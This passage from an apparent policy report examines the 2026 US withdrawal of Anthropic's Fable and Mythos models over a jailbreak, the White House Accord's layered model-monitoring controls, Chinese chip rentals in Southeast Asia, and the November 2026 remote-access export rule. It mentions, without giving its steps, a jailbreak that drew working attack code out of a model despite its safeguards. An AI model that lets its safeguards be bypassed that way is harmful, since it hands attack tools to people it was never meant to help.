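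Commerce could reply that access to a model is almost as good as possession, because a rival can distill it by training its own model on enough of the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unpersuasive, because the rules on releases to foreign nationals exempt finished programs even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from them. Rozenshtein sees more promise in treating particular outputs, such as working attack code, as the controlled technology. On that theory, though, the government could justify a ban on all foreign use only by showing that the model's safeguards were inadequate, which was the point in dispute.

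Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of its export bureau, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that none had needed to (S&P Global, 2026). The order's doubtful legal basis was enough to withdraw the models briefly, because Anthropic obeyed within hours and lawsuits take months, but a pacing regime would have to survive in court for years.

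### The models' return and the GPT-5.6 release

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of both the institutions and Anthropic could use it.

OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models the same day, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The administration had asked for this restriction, which lasted about two weeks. OpenAI had good reason not to treat the request as optional, because its main competitor had just lost two products overnight. It objected to making such vetting "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

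Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30. In return, DW reports, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

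Foreign institutions had to wait longer than American ones. Shortly before Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, Anthropic was negotiating with the government over Mythos access for its international partners. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that allied governments had lost tools they used for their own cyber defense. European officials complained of depending on decisions made in Washington. Anthropic had invited the UK's AI Security Institute to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Under Lutnick's letter, the institute's British staff needed an American license to keep using the model.

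### Why the order worked

Anthropic is an American company whose managers a US court can punish. It controlled the only authorized copies of the weights, and people used the models through its own service or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also American. Anthropic could therefore cut off users in every country at once, and the government did not need to locate any chips.

The company also could not have escaped the order by moving abroad. Sending the model weights to a foreign data center would have been the clearest violation, because even lawyers who doubt that access is an export agree that the weights are probably technology that export controls can cover.

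The government was less able to detect the problem. It learned of the jailbreak from an outside source, reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

### Where it would have failed

If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on June 9, people in many countries would have had copies by June 12 and could have run the model without its classifiers. Commerce could only have stopped Anthropic from distributing more copies. The export regulations also exempt software that is already widely available. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls on open-weight models have to work at other chokepoints.

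Commerce cannot switch off a model that a foreign developer such as Moonshot runs in China, but it can make the model harder to use in the United States. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists measures that officials have considered, including trade blacklisting and a rule that US companies hosting Chinese models must guarantee the models' security. None of these would affect users in Brazil or Indonesia. The June order did not cover Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, although that model could reproduce the exploit that had caused the alarm.

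The order had little effect on work inside Anthropic. American staff were free to use Mythos 5 for research and to train its successor. The company's foreign researchers lost access for two weeks, and Rozenshtein notes that some of them might have been needed to fix the problem. A longer ban could badly damage a laboratory that depends on foreign talent, but it would slow research only as a side effect. The order would not have affected a company that kept its best model for its own American researchers. Amodei's later proposals for a law would also cover internal use.

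### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework Trump had ordered was ready in August. White House staff went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, and decided not to publish it. According to sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Models with published weights are exempt.

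During the 30-day review, the company would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit its own employees' access. That could slow research as well as sales. But officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, so a developer might use a new model internally for months before the restrictions began.

Companies outside the meeting do not know what will apply to them, and smaller developers complain about this in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The framework was still secret in October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns whether a company in the program may share its models with foreign governments. If it may not, Britain's testers could lose early access to American models even when Washington does not object to their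 release.

### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term that he ordered agencies the same day to adopt in place of "artificial intelligence". The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. They committed their companies to four layers of control:

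1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Unlike the June letter, the Accord covers training, but nobody can enforce it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the heads of Microsoft and other large technology companies attended the meeting without signing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord provides for no common auditor or standard testing method.

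The Accord also doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Its text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes almost in full, contains no waiting period and no level of capability at which a company must stop. The auditor checks that a company's controls operate as intended, so a company could pass every audit while developing new models as fast as it could. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

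### Whether governments should have this power

Giving the government the power to block a release has more support than the June dispute suggests. CGTN (2026) reported that Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, called voluntary frameworks insufficient and wants the government to be able to block dangerous systems. On the night its models were withdrawn, Anthropic said it also supported such a power, provided that the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Speed is the best argument for letting officials act first. If the jailbreak had been as serious as Sacks believed, months of rulemaking would have been far too slow.

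Most of the criticism concerns how the government used its power. The Cato Institute (2026) calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse than formal licensing, because a company has nothing definite to challenge. Cato also concludes that companies that refuse the voluntary tests can expect retaliation. But Anthropic had worked with the government for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards, which suggests that taking part gives a company little protection if officials later change their minds.

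RANE, a risk-analysis firm, warns that such restrictions could drive customers to Chinese rivals. The nineteen days lost were at most about a tenth of the 6 to 12 months by which Amodei thinks US developers lead. The loss of trust may matter more, because a foreign hospital or bank that saw Fable withdrawn in an evening has a reason to prefer a model it can run itself, and many of the best such models are Chinese.

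The secrecy is harder to defend than the power. A Semafor columnist offers the mild explanation that officials have not yet worked out a method worth hiding. There is also a case for keeping the test questions classified, since developers could train their models to pass a published test. But publishing the deadlines, the definition of covered models or a right of appeal would not help an attacker. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump in September to publish the framework.

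Published criteria would also help show whether officials were treating companies equally. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Neither fact proves that Lutnick acted out of hostility, but Commerce has never explained why OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Anthropic says could produce the same exploit, stayed on sale.

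## Chinese developers renting chips in Southeast Asia

When a Chinese company trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia, no government has the kind of control over the work that Washington had over Fable 5. US export rules bar Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips, including the B200, to China. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent the same chips abroad, and newspapers have traced several such deals.

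### ByteDance and Aolani

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, the chips would come in 500 racks of 72, worth about $2.5 billion in total. Aivres, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia chips, would supply them. Aolani Cloud would own and operate the hardware and rent it to ByteDance.

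Aolani was small for such a purchase. Investors including the Singapore venture-capital firm K3 Ventures set it up in late 2023 under a Cayman Islands holding company, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. It had been leasing H100 servers in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025. Its existing hardware was worth about $100 million, about 4% of the new cluster's price, and it is unclear who would pay for the rest.

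The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports* attributes the number of chips to unnamed people familiar with the matter. TechNode Global reports that Reuters could not immediately verify the number. Aolani's spokesman confirmed the $100 million figure, and the company said that its customers do not own the chips or have claims over them. In a public statement, Nvidia defended the rules that allow such clouds but did not confirm the size of this one.

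The March reports also describe a plan and do not establish that Aolani installed all 500 racks. In September, Aolani (2026) announced a computing agreement with Nvidia. 界面's *Aolani与英伟达合作，在东南亚扩建AI算力中心基础设施* (2026) reports that the agreement would raise the company's capacity above 100 megawatts, with sites in Malaysia and the Philippines expected in early 2027. If a rack draws about 120 kilowatts, 500 racks need 60 megawatts before cooling, so Aolani is at least building on the scale that the Journal described.

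The plan was lawful in March because the 2023 US controls mainly governed where chips were shipped, not who used them afterwards. Exports to Malaysia usually needed no US license, and ByteDance was not on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Aolani's ownership of the chips also mattered, because Commerce requires a license for sales to companies with Chinese parents. The Biden administration had written a rule that would have covered such rentals, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*.

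### A frontier-sized run in 41 days

The B200's published speed is about 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so suppose that they achieve 35 percent of that speed:

36,000 × 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.35 ≈ 2.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (2.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>) ≈ 3.5 million seconds ≈ 41 days

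At 25 percent utilization the same run would take 57 days, and at 45 percent it would take 32.

A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is large enough for a frontier model, since by Kaplan's figures most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (one of the numbers in the weights) for each token of training data, so 10<sup>26</sup> operations would train a model with 400 billion parameters on about 40 trillion tokens. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and only those count in this calculation, so the complete model could have several trillion parameters.

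The calculation leaves out the experiments before the run and the reinforcement learning after it. ByteDance could do both on the same chips, which could perform nearly 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a full year. It would also need some of the chips to serve its users outside China.

### Smaller rentals

In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase, according to the Wall Street Journal article *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025). The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers there with advanced Nvidia chips, probably some 2,400 chips at the usual eight to a server. The engineers loaded the data onto the servers, planning to build a model and take it home.

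INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, rents chips in Indonesia. The telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison bought 32 racks containing 2,304 Blackwell chips from Aivres for about $100 million. Indosat made the purchase only after Aivres had found INF Tech as a tenant, according to the Journal's sources, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. The racks were in place in Jakarta by October 2025. Indosat's chief executive did not discuss the contract but said that American and Chinese customers are subject to the same regulations. INF Tech said that it does no military research and complies with US export controls.

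The Chinese company Inspur, which the US government blacklisted in 2023 over alleged work on supercomputers for China's military, owns a third of the parent company of Aivres, the seller, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. Export lawyers still told the Journal that the deal complied with US rules.

Outside Malaysia, ByteDance was reportedly considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia, and its Singapore subsidiary rented more than 2,000 B200s in Norway from the British operator Nscale (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). The table uses the same speed and utilization for each cluster.

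| Cluster and tenant | Blackwell chips | Days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, ByteDance (planned) | 36,000 | 41 |
| Indonesia, ByteDance (under consideration) | 7,000 | 210 |
| Indonesia, INF Tech | 2,304 | 638 |
| Norway, ByteDance | 2,000 | 735 |

Only the Aolani cluster could finish a run of this size in a couple of months. The smaller clusters are more useful for experiments, fine-tuning, specialized models or serving users.

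### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is under investigation, but not for renting out chips. It brought Nvidia servers to Malaysia and legally supplied computing from them to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to unnamed Journal sources cited in ETV Bharat's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026). Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran the chips in a data center belonging to the Malaysian group YTL, according to a New York Times report cited in Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). Alibaba signed with Megaspeed through a Singapore shell company under a Cayman Islands entity that Alibaba ultimately owns, according to documents reviewed by Bloomberg and described in The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*.

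The suspected offense is diversion, which means moving chips to a place or user the rules forbid. The Journal reported that some of the servers went on to a technology company in Shanghai. Bloomberg found that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang, a former head of Megaspeed, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). That link alone does not show that the chips came from Megaspeed.

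Officials have confirmed much less. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies to the Entity List because of a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule does not state that any diversion occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, and has hired a US law firm to count its chips.

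The Ministry of Home Affairs (2026), in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang*, reports that police found too little evidence that Huang had committed an offense over the suspected false declarations. But they concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role, and they warned her and barred her from returning to Singapore. They are still investigating the company and six other people.

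### What tenants and operators gain

Chinese developers want more advanced chips than they can import. ByteDance planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Washington allowed the sales, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026). Singapore operators told the Financial Times that Chinese demand grew after April 2025, when the United States tightened restrictions on the weaker chips Nvidia had designed for China.

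Chinese developers can train a model on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, then bring the weights home and answer users' requests on Chinese chips. Private data cannot leave China, so any fine-tuning on Chinese users' data has to happen there. A limit on foreign rentals would therefore affect pretraining more than this later work.

One large tenant can provide most of an operator's revenue. ByteDance's subsidiary supplied 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Megaspeed's revenue rose from nothing in 2023 to $294 million in 2024, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026), although it still made a loss. Operators that depend on one tenant have little commercial reason to ask what it is training, and a strong commercial reason to keep its name private.

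### Malaysia

Data centers have become a large part of Malaysia's economy. They attracted nearly $100 billion between 2021 and November 2026, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. In the first nine months of 2026, they made up 35.2 percent of the investment Malaysia approved, or about $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. Much of this business serves Chinese customers with American chips, so Malaysia has reason to avoid a quarrel with either the American or the Chinese government.

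In June 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry responded cautiously to the story of the hard drives. It promised to check whether anyone had broken Malaysian law, but noted that AI chips were not controlled goods under that law and that data centers were free to make their own commercial decisions, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). China's foreign ministry said that Chinese firms must obey local law and that it opposed coercing other countries into restricting cooperation with China.

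A month later, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export, re-export or transship high-performance US AI chips. Importing them still needs no permit, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. The rule targets chip smuggling, so it does not affect a tenant that sends only model weights home.

In November 2026 the ministry repeated that Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it expects companies to take them into account. Days later the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centers to comply with the new US rule on rentals. The two positions are compatible because Malaysia can advise companies to obey American law without punishing those that don't.

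Malaysia also lacks information about data center operators' customers. Johari said his ministry did not yet have details of those in China. An analyst at MBSB Research said operators had never had to disclose their customers and that most had signed confidentiality agreements. Some data centers only provide space and power for other companies' servers and may not know who ultimately uses the chips.

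Malaysia's government now wants a law to monitor data centers and their use of chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Operators would have to disclose their electricity consumption and the number of AI chips they import. A data center bill should reach parliament in 2027. The chip disclosures would cover only chips subject to US export controls. That limit makes sense for avoiding conflict with Washington, but it would leave a serious gap in a pacing regime, because an operator could fill a building with Chinese-made chips without having to declare any of them.

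### Singapore

Singapore matters here more as a place to register companies than as a place to put chips. Megaspeed has its headquarters there, and ByteDance and Alibaba have rented chips through Singapore companies. The servers in the Megaspeed investigation passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market.

Like Malaysia, Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it does prosecute people who lie about where goods are going. Between February 2025 and July 2026, it charged four people and four companies with offenses that include fraud over server purchases, which carries up to 20 years in prison. This approach protects Singapore's reputation as a trading hub without committing it to Washington's policy on China. The police therefore have no grounds to investigate a company that truthfully declares a Chinese tenant.

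### What each government could have known

The United States had the earliest opportunity to look into these rentals. Nvidia vets its cloud partners before they receive chips, and Aolani was already renting H100s to ByteDance in February 2025. Commerce could have asked Nvidia about Aolani's customers then, as it asked for Nvidia's records of sales to Megaspeed that May. But export officials did not start listing the countries where Chinese companies rent chips until the summer of 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that nearly matched the best American ones. A former Commerce official told the Journal that the withdrawn Biden rule would have let the government examine the customers as well as the exporters.

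Malaysia could have counted the servers as they arrived, because importers declare them to customs even when they need no permit. A commercial trade database shows a shipment of Nvidia circuit boards reaching Speedmatrix on November 18, 2025, five months after Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list. Trade officials also made routine visits to the data centers that Speedmatrix used. Yet Malaysiakini's *Miti* reports that Johari said on November 10, 2026, that the ministry had not started an investigation because nobody had shown it evidence of a breach.

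Singapore had Megaspeed's accounts, which showed assets rising from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, while the cash-flow statement showed less than $1 million going into investments. Supplier credit or customers' money could lawfully explain the gap, but the gap was a good reason to ask who was paying for the chips. Singapore police opened an investigation on their own initiative in February 2025. American investigators had been looking at Megaspeed since 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), but Singapore learned of their interest only on June 24, 2025, when US officials came to inspect the company.

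Cooperation remained poor after that. Singapore's police asked the US authorities several times for help getting records from Supermicro, an American server supplier, and say they have received little. In Malaysia, Johari said "we cannot simply accuse" and wanted to see shipping documents before acting on American suspicions.

China was probably best placed to find out what the tenants were training, because it could have asked ByteDance, Alibaba or INF Tech directly. The other governments were mostly trying to find out where the chips were and who was paying for them. Even that took a long time. Singapore's police needed a year to decide they could not charge Huang. In a year, a cluster the size of Aolani's could complete eight runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and most of a ninth.

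## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips

On November 19, 2026, the United States extended its restrictions on selling advanced chips to Chinese companies to cover renting them as well. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued the new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. Comments are open until January 19, 2027. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

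### Which rentals need a license

The central provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, covers data centers everywhere outside the United States. It applies to anyone who exports advanced chips, sends them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within one. They need a license if they know the chips are going to a data center that gives covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the numbers it works on. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. There are 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran, according to National Law Review (2026).

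The license requirement applies to the chips rather than the rental contract, but BIS treats a change in the chips' use as a transfer. Suppose a Malaysian operator buys 1,000 B200s to serve local banks and a year later rents 500 of them to a Chinese company. Although the chips haven't moved, in the bureau's view the operator has made a transfer within Malaysia and needs a license, even if someone else imported the chips. WilmerHale notes that American companies' data centers abroad get no exception.

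BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", separate sites that share work and data as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a tenant's chips between two connected buildings. A digital link is enough for sites to count as linked. WilmerHale's summary suggests that BIS also adds up the access of all covered companies at a site. If so, ten Chinese tenants with 40 B200s each would put a data center over the limit, although none of them could train a large model alone.

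A covered company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a middleman either. In the preamble, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS extends the rule to customers from any country who train or help train models for a covered company, or provide models to one. On a literal reading, the rule would apply to an Indian start-up that trained a model in Thailand and sold it to a bank in Shanghai. The start-up's chip supplier would then need to know who was going to buy the model, possibly before the start-up itself knew.

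The rule also disregards where a subsidiary is registered. Alibaba's Singapore shell company would count as Chinese because its ultimate parent is Chinese. Suppliers must also ask about indirect ownership and control, which the bureau intends as a safeguard against spin-offs and corporate restructurings, according to National Law Review.

The rule has one exemption, for "commercial recommender systems", which only rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, as an online shop or a video feed does. The exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS, and the exemption does not cover systems that generate new content. ByteDance could therefore rent any number of chips to choose videos for TikTok users but not to train a chatbot. The same chips can do either job, so the exemption depends on the tenant never switching them from one to the other. Even an honest tenant could move its recommendation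 work onto rented chips and use the chips it owns for language models.

### What suppliers must find out

"Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking. BIS expects the seller of chips or servers to obtain information about how the data center checks its customers, and to be able to hand it over. The information must show whether people or companies from the covered countries own or control any of those customers. If the data center cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use until the seller resolves the doubt.

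Nvidia vetted its cloud partners before the rule. Now all companies that ship advanced chips to foreign data centers, and all server makers in between, have a legal reason to vet their customers. Sellers who need no license must also warn the buyer that a later change of use may require one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

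Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that operators may need to learn about their customers' customers to meet these duties, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to ask. In Malaysia, where most operators have signed confidentiality agreements, many will have to renegotiate with their tenants or stop buying American chips.

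Data centers that were already renting significant capacity to covered companies have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". BIS will consider applications case by case but has not published its criteria. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that BIS has also not explained what happens to a data center that applies on time but is still waiting for a decision in February. A cluster the size of the one ByteDance planned in Malaysia could complete two training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP within the 90 days.

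### How much computing 12 million TPP is

A B200's 2,250 trillion operations a second, times 16 bits, give a TPP of 36,000. The threshold divided by 36,000 is 333.3, so a tenant can rent 333 B200s without a license but not 334. National Law Review worked out the equivalents for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
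| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

This is a low limit. Five racks draw about 0.6 megawatts, whereas in May 2025 BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. The 36,000 B200s planned for ByteDance would be 108 times the limit, and the 2,000 that its subsidiary rented in Norway are six times the limit.

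A tenant that stays just under the limit can still do useful work. At 35 percent utilization, the figure used above for ByteDance's cluster, 333 B200s would perform this many operations in a year:

333 × 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.35 × 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> ≈ 8 × 10<sup>24</sup>

A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take them 12 years. But 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations would train a model with 100 billion parameters on about 13 trillion tokens, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That much compute would also be enough for a great deal of fine-tuning or many small experiments.

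The threshold limits how much capacity a tenant can use at any one time, regardless of how long the tenant uses it. It also applies separately to each data center or linked group. A Chinese company could rent 333 B200s from each of ten unconnected operators, none of which would have to know about the others. The 3,330 chips could not easily work on a single training run, and if the tenant connected them for that purpose, BIS might well treat the sites as linked. Without being connected, the chips could still run ten separate experiments or serve users.

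An older provision narrows this gap. Section 744.23, which dates from 2023, requires a license for shipments "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. BIS now interprets those words to include shipments to a data center where such a company uses more than half its computing capacity. The test has no minimum size, so under this interpretation a Chinese tenant cannot have even a small data center to itself. It would have to rent its 333 chips in a building where other customers use more than that.

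### Licenses for five countries

A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers these countries likely places for smugglers to divert chips. When deciding on applications, it will consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well the country cooperates with American enforcement, according to another National Law Review (2026) article. Malaysia may find it harder to get chips because it does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

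Recipients with an American parent need no license under this part if the supplier files a monthly report. The report must list the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, and the type, TPP and number of chips. Microsoft could therefore keep expanding in Malaysia, while Aolani, which has a Cayman Islands holding company, would have to apply for a license for every new shipment even if it had no Chinese tenants.

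Law firms describe the position of the United Arab Emirates differently. Holland & Knight lists a license requirement for the UAE among the rule's new provisions. Legal 500 says the rule preserves the favorable treatment the UAE received in July 2026, when BIS amended its country groups. Under that arrangement, most shipments of advanced chips need a license, and BIS presumes it will approve the application. Shipments need no license if the recipient and all the users are on an approved list.

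The two accounts agree about what an exporter must do today. BIS's own summary of the rule names only the other five countries. The accounts probably disagree because of the way BIS rewrote the regulations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule restores older country-by-country requirements, which a worldwide requirement had replaced in 2025. The UAE provision can therefore be a new addition to the regulations without changing much for exporters. Section 744.24 applies to data centers in the UAE that rent to Chinese companies, as it does to those elsewhere.

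### How the law reached this point

For nearly twenty years, cloud companies worked on the understanding that providing computing power was not an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). BIS had told them that a provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". This position made sense when the typical customer used the cloud for ordinary business tasks such as payroll. It became a problem for the US government after October 2022, when it restricted sales of AI chips to China.

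In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a different approach. American cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The government would have learned what some customers were training, which it does not learn under the 2026 rule. But the proposal covered American cloud services, so it would not have applied to a Malaysian operator with its own servers. The Biden administration left office without finishing the rule.

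The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule required a license to send advanced chips almost anywhere, sorted countries into tiers and limited how many chips most of them could receive. Each customer could import 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, or about 1,700 H100s. A data center operator could import more if BIS approved it under a special program. The rule also controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, which would have made it harder for a Chinese company to train such a model abroad and bring it back to China.

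American companies and allied governments objected to the Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The administration promised a replacement but did not publish one for 18 months. On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until Congress had received it (Holland & Knight, 2026), which left the policy's legal status in doubt. The November rule repealed the Diffusion Rule.

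The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled chips over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a Senate version, but the bill has not become law.

Later that week BIS set conditions for selling some Nvidia chips to China itself. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) required buyers to screen remote users and capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the number sold to customers in the United States. BIS was therefore already making the screening of remote users a condition of some sales by early 2026, and the November rule made this kind of condition general.

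### Whether Commerce had the authority

The main legal objection is that Commerce has regulated a service without authority from Congress. Congress gave BIS power over the export of goods, software and technology. A Malaysian company that rents its servers to a Chinese one exports nothing from the United States, and the chips stay where they are. WilmerHale points out that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute.

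The government can answer that the rule still regulates goods, because the chips crossed a border and American export controls often depend on what the buyer will do with a product. This argument is much better than the one behind the June order against Anthropic, because in that case the weights never left the company's servers.

BIS's case is strongest for new shipments, where it is asking the exporter about the buyer's plans, as it has done with many other products. Calling it a "transfer" when an operator rents installed chips to a new tenant is harder to defend. The case is weakest for rentals that began before November 19, since the operator has not changed anything. WilmerHale could not find which prohibition the 90-day licenses are supposed to lift.

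These arguments may not reach a court for some time. The operators with the most to lose are foreign companies, and they have a strong reason not to sue the bureau because they need its permission for their next shipment.

### Whether old rentals were illegal

BIS also maintains that many existing rentals were never legal. In the preamble, it writes that the 2023 control has always covered shipments when a Chinese company was the real purchaser or the main remote user of the data center receiving them. It advises companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves.

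The rule could affect Nscale and Indosat if their Chinese tenants use more than half of a data center, and Aolani if a Chinese company pays, even indirectly, for its planned cluster.

Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims "significant but contestable", which understates the doubt about them. The 2023 wording can reasonably cover a Chinese company that buys chips through a front. But it is a stretch to say that the wording always covered renting, because the bureau's published guidance said that computing services were not exports. As recently as May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told genuine data center operators who otherwise followed the regulations that they did not have to stop using their chips "until further notice". This was not a promise that past deals were lawful, but an operator could easily have read it as one.

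The claim also makes the 90-day license less attractive, because an operator that applies has to describe its existing rental to the agency that may consider it a violation. Some operators may prefer to end or continue the rental without telling the agency.

### The case for and against controlling the cloud

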